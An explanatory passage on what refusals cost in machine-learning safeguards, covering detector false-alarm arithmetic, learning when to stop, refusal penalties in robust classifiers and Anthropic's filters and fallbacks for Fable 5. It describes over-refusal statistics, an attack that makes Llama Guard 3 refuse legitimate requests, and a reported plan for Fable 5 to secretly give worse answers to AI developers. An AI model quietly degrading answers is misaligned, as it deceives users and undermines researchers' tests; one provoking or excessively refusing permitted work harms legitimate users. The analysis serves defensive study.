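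Without such checks, the argument relies on estimates of attack rates that are largely judgement. Raff and colleagues found only eight suitable cases, and several involved researchers rather than criminals. There may be few known attacks because attacks are rare, or because victims have not noticed them.

A robust model is most useful when attackers can study it at leisure, because someone has stolen it or it runs on customers' own computers. One of the eight cases involved the antivirus program Cylance, which anyone could install and examine. Researchers found that adding strings from its list of trusted software to a malicious file could make the file look harmless. Raff and colleagues consider robust learning one of the few workable remedies there. They also point out that the trick was a rediscovery of the 2005 "good word" attack on spam filters.

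## What does refusing cost?

Raff and colleagues argue that attacks are usually too rare to justify a robust model. Rarity is also a problem for detectors, because when nearly every input is legitimate, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests, and ten of them are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests will stop nine attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and p the share of requests that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

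d · p / (d · p + f · (1 − p))

About 0.09% of alarms are real, or one in about 1,100. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.05% would cut false alarms to about 500, and one alarm in 57 would be real. Catching all ten attacks with the false positive rate still at 1% would help much less, since only one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Researchers tested many of the detectors described earlier at a false positive rate of about 5%, which would mean 50,000 false alarms here.

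If the service automatically refuses every flagged request, then for each attack it stops, it turns away about 1,100 legitimate requests at the 1% rate and 56 at the 0.05% rate. Automatic refusal makes sense only if an attack does at least that many times as much harm as a wrong refusal. An advert that gets past a spam filter probably doesn't, but help with a biological weapon clearly does.

Human review avoids mistaken refusals but takes time. At five minutes per alarm, 10,000 alarms take more than 800 hours and 500 take about 42. Reviewers who see a thousand false alarms for every real one may also stop looking closely. So when attacks are rare, human review is realistic only if the false positive rate is very low or a second automatic test removes most of the false alarms first.

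### Stopping partway through a task

A filter can refuse one message and move on to the next, but a robot or car that stops partway through a task leaves it unfinished and may already have made a mistake. *Learning When to Stop*, by Goel, Pei and Wang, extends PQ learning to such tasks with an algorithm called SeqRejectron.

The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by imitating an expert. It has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only of the expert's situations in the new environment. For example, a carmaker might have full data from its own vehicles but only dashcam footage from other cities. The algorithm has three steps.

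1. Keep every policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions, and pick one of them to run.
2. Choose a small set of "validators" from the policies that remain.
3. Run the chosen policy, and stop as soon as any validator would act differently.

The expert's own policy is among those that fit the recordings, but the agent doesn't know which one it is. SeqRejectron therefore chooses validators that work whichever one it is. On nearly all the recordings from the new environment, some validator has to object no later than the point where the chosen policy would first depart from the expert's. If the agent may stop too late in 5% of cases, sets of 20 validators are enough, however long the task is and however many policies fit the data. (The full algorithm combines several such sets for reliability.)

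The guarantee has two parts. With high probability, the agent rarely stops in the training environment, and until it stops in the new one, it does little worse than the expert. For a class of N policies and n recordings of each kind, both limits shrink roughly in proportion to

√(log N / n)

These limits do not depend on the number of steps in the task. Running Rejectron separately at each step would give a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps, so a 100-step task could require 10,000 times as much data. But the constants are large, so with a million policies and a million recordings of each kind, the limits are still about 14% at 95% confidence.

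Some policies choose their actions partly at random, so two of them can differ slightly at every step without clearly disagreeing. For these policies, SeqRejectron adds up the differences and stops when the total exceeds a budget. If one policy turns left with probability 0.5 and a validator does so with probability 0.8, the difference (a squared Hellinger distance) is about 0.05 per step. With a budget of 0.5, SeqRejectron would stop at the tenth step. The guarantee is weaker here because halving the limits can take sixteen times as many labelled recordings.

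Goel, Pei and Wang tested a simplified version in five simulated environments. The agent learned from 30 demonstrations, and the expert took over whenever it stopped. The last column shows how much of the performance gap between the agent alone and the expert these takeovers closed.

| Task | Change from training | Episodes stopped in the training environment | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
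| Swinging up a pendulum | 40% heavier | 2.4% | 99.8% |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 6.2% | 98% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 2.4% | 89% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 3.5% | 61% |
| Two-legged walking | Motors at 40% of their torque | 1.6% | 51% |

Randomly selected validators did about as well, except on the pendulum. The experiments therefore support the idea of stopping at a disagreement more than they support this way of choosing validators. The method also needs recordings of an expert in the new environment, which may not exist before deployment.

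### When stopping is dangerous

The main guarantee covers only the agent's performance before it stops, so a car that drove well and then halted in the fast lane of a foggy motorway would get a perfect score. The guarantee also sets no fixed limit on how often the agent stops in the new environment. If that environment is very different from the old one, the agent could stop nearly every time.

A second version of the guarantee covers the whole task, including what happens after the expert takes over, but it assumes the expert can do so at any moment without penalty. Timing mattered even in the simulations. When the walking robot received a single shove at the start, handing over to the expert did not help, because the situations the robot met later looked familiar. In one variant of Space Invaders, handing over late gave worse results than letting the agent continue.

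Rules for automated vehicles treat stopping as a driving task in its own right. The engineering standard SAE J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't continue. A Level 3 system may rely on a driver who is ready to take over, but a Level 4 system has to reach this state without help.

Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, a car whose driver doesn't respond to a request to take over normally waits at least ten seconds and then slows down, braking at no more than about 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 160 while braking to a stop. The car therefore has to keep driving safely for about half a kilometre after it asks the driver to take over.

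Even a slow manoeuvre can do harm if the system misjudges the situation. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. A procedure for stopping safely also has to work outside the training region, since that is where the car will use it.

### Charging more for refusing small changes

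Tests of image classifiers can also overlook the drawbacks of refusal. Tramèr's definition of a robust detector, for example, counts any refusal of an altered picture as a success, however small the change. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can be misleading. By this measure, a method called CCAT had 75.5% robust accuracy on handwritten digits when changes of up to 0.4 were allowed, and it refused only 1.8% of unaltered digits. But for 99.3% of the digits, a change of at most 0.02 made it refuse.

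One remedy is to give every refusal a fixed penalty, as Chow's rule does. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) trains a classifier and its refusal rule together against attacks, with a refusal penalty between 0 and ½ of the penalty for an error. At zero, the model could refuse everything. At ½ or more, refusing would be no better than guessing at random between two labels, which is wrong only half the time.

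Chen and colleagues instead make the price depend on the size of the change. A model should be able to classify a barely altered picture, so refusing it costs nearly as much as an error. Refusing a heavily altered picture costs little. For a change of size r and a budget of ε, one version of the price is

(1 − r/ε)ᵗ

With a budget of 8 brightness steps and t = 2, the penalty for a refusal is 0.56 after a change of 2 steps and 0.06 after a change of 6. A simpler version applies the full penalty for changes up to some fraction of the budget and no penalty for larger changes. In both versions, the attacker chooses between causing a wrong answer and causing a refusal after a very small change, depending on which does more damage.

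Their method, CPR, is a fast version of the detector from Tramèr's theorem. It starts with an adversarially trained classifier and refuses an input if PGD finds a different label nearby. Suppose the attacker's budget is 8 steps and a picture lies 6 steps from the decision boundary. If CPR refuses everything within 2 steps of the boundary, it classifies the picture correctly after any change of less than 4 steps. A larger change within the budget can move the picture into the refusal zone, but not out the other side.

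The table shows the average loss on CIFAR-10, where 0 is perfect and 1 means the attacker always causes the full loss. The first two result columns use a budget of 8 steps, and the last uses 16, twice the budget used in training.

| Method | Refusing altered pictures is free | Price falls with size (t = 2) | Same price, budget of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| PGD training, refusing at low confidence | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.895 |
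| TRADES, refusing at low confidence | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.849 |
| TRADES with CPR | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.787 |

CPR is a clear improvement, though an attacker can still cause a loss on more than 40% of pictures. On handwritten digits at t = 2, it did worse than TRADES with a confidence threshold (0.130 against 0.075), because it refused large changes that the classifier could have handled. Each prediction on CIFAR-10 also takes ten extra PGD steps. Chen and colleagues combined several adaptive attacks in their tests, but they designed the main ones themselves, and stronger attacks by others could raise these losses.

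### Provoked refusals

An attacker may want a safeguard to refuse legitimate requests, because this denies other people a service without the attacker having to break into the server. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) demonstrated this on safety filters for language models. Many applications wrap the user's words in a fixed template before sending them to the model. Adding a short, innocuous-looking piece of text to the template made Llama Guard 3, a widely available filter, block over 97% of legitimate requests.

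That result assumes the attacker knows everything about the filter, which is realistic when its parameters are public. The attacker also needs to change the template, for example by exploiting a software flaw or tricking the user into installing a corrupted one. Someone with that much access could do other damage, but repeated refusals look like the result of an overcautious filter and may attract less suspicion than a crash.

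The usual tests of a safeguard measure false positives on ordinary requests, so they miss refusals that an attacker provokes deliberately. Lowering the threshold to catch more attacks would probably also make refusals easier to provoke. The consequences depend on what happens after an alarm. If a company closes accounts automatically, an attacker could trigger false alarms to get a victim locked out.

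### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Companies that run language models have to keep false alarms rare across a huge number of requests. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its approach in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company's filters learn from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. For instance, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons.

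In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. Anthropic said the increase was not statistically significant, but at that rate, a million conversations would include 3,800 additional refusals. The filters also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both costs by using two stages. A linear probe on the model's activations checks every exchange. If its score is high, a separate language model examines the exchange too, and the final score is

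0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (second model's score)

If the probe's score is 2 and the second model's is −3, the total is −0.25, so the second model's score can cancel a false alarm from the probe. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", which records decisions without enforcing them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests. At those rates, out of a million requests, the second model would check about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500.

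The table compares the systems they built. It gives the added computation relative to their version of the 2025 design.

| System | Added computation | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

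Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the paper's table, however, the team's version of the older design refused only 0.073%, which suggests a smaller improvement of about a third. The 0.38% also came from a sample of conversations, each of which can contain many requests. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. If some of the refused queries were harmful, the false alarm rate is below 0.05%.

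### Falling back to a weaker model

These filters covered a narrow set of topics, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with much broader filters, because it considered the model capable enough to give serious help with cyberattacks and dangerous biology. Anthropic's apps pass a flagged request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user, rather than refusing the request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5% of sessions. The company said it had made the filters stricter than ideal so that it could release the model sooner.

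Anthropic initially planned for Fable 5 to give subtly worse answers to anyone who seemed to be developing an advanced language model, without telling them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that researchers objected strongly, partly because they could no longer trust their own tests of the model. Anthropic switched to a visible fallback a day after the launch. It apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" (Fortune, 2026) and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

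Secretly degrading an answer is worse for a legitimate user than refusing, because the user may rely on the bad answer instead of looking elsewhere. But it also makes it harder for an attacker to find a way around the filter, because the attacker can't tell when the filter has acted.

On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to the model after a US government export control directive. Harvey (2026) reports in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* that access had returned by early July with new guardrails.

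A fallback can prevent much of the accuracy loss that refusals cause. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly through Anthropic's programming interface get a refusal unless they switch the fallback on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the independent testing company Vals AI measured 93.2% accuracy with the fallback and 55.6% when it counted refusals as failures.

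The fallback did worse on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests extended work with software tools, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The completion rate was 17.6% for tasks that the filters passed to Opus 4.8, sometimes partway through. The two groups contained different tasks, so the fallback may not explain the whole difference.

### Who gets refused

An average refusal rate can hide that a few groups of users get most of the refusals. Across all of Vals AI's tests, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.1% to 74.9%. Yet the model refused nearly every question about biology or cybersecurity, so biologists effectively had a different product from most people, for whom the filters hardly mattered. Understanding AI found that even "What is protein?" triggered a fallback in the first days.

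Some of this unevenness is hard to avoid, because legitimate experts ask the questions that most resemble an attacker's. The blood pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Cunningham and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when their linear probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

Better filters can interfere with fewer harmless requests. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules for Fable 5's filter to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's tests, mostly because the new filter lets through everyday questions about health and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and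 Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for the later Fable 5.1 because that model was better at hacking. Its filters raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

These figures cover only differences between fields of work. A developer would have to measure separately whether refusals also differ by users' language, nationality or other personal characteristics.

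### Refusing, deferring, asking and falling back

A system that suspects an attack should intervene when

p · H > (1 − p) · c

where p is the probability of an attack, H is the harm that intervening would prevent, and c is the cost of intervening on a legitimate request. If H is 10,000 times the cost of a wrong refusal, refusing makes sense once p exceeds about 0.01%. A fallback that preserves nine tenths of the request's value cuts c to a tenth, so the system can intervene at about 0.001%. This helps explain why Anthropic accepted fallbacks in up to 5% of Fable 5's sessions, when its earlier system aimed to refuse well under 1% of requests.

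Falling back on a substitute works only if the substitute can't cause the same harm. Opus 4.8 was a reasonable substitute because the danger came from Fable 5's greater abilities. If an image classifier may have misread a stop sign, a weaker classifier would be a poor substitute because the same attack would probably fool both. A car needs a different fallback, such as a simple, well-tested procedure for pulling over.

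Deferring to a person can preserve the full value of a request if the person is competent and has time to act. A doctor can review a scan the next morning, but a driver may have only seconds to understand the situation. Deferring also requires enough people to handle the false alarms.

A system that asks a question instead of refusing keeps control and can learn from the answer. The agent studied by Plaut and colleagues asks less and less often because it learns this way, and in concept extrapolation one answer can settle which of two goals people intended. But the person who answers has to be trustworthy. An attacker will give a plausible story to a chatbot that asks why they want to know about a toxin. Anthropic has therefore begun to check who users are instead, through a verification programme that gives life scientists access to models with more permissive biology filters.
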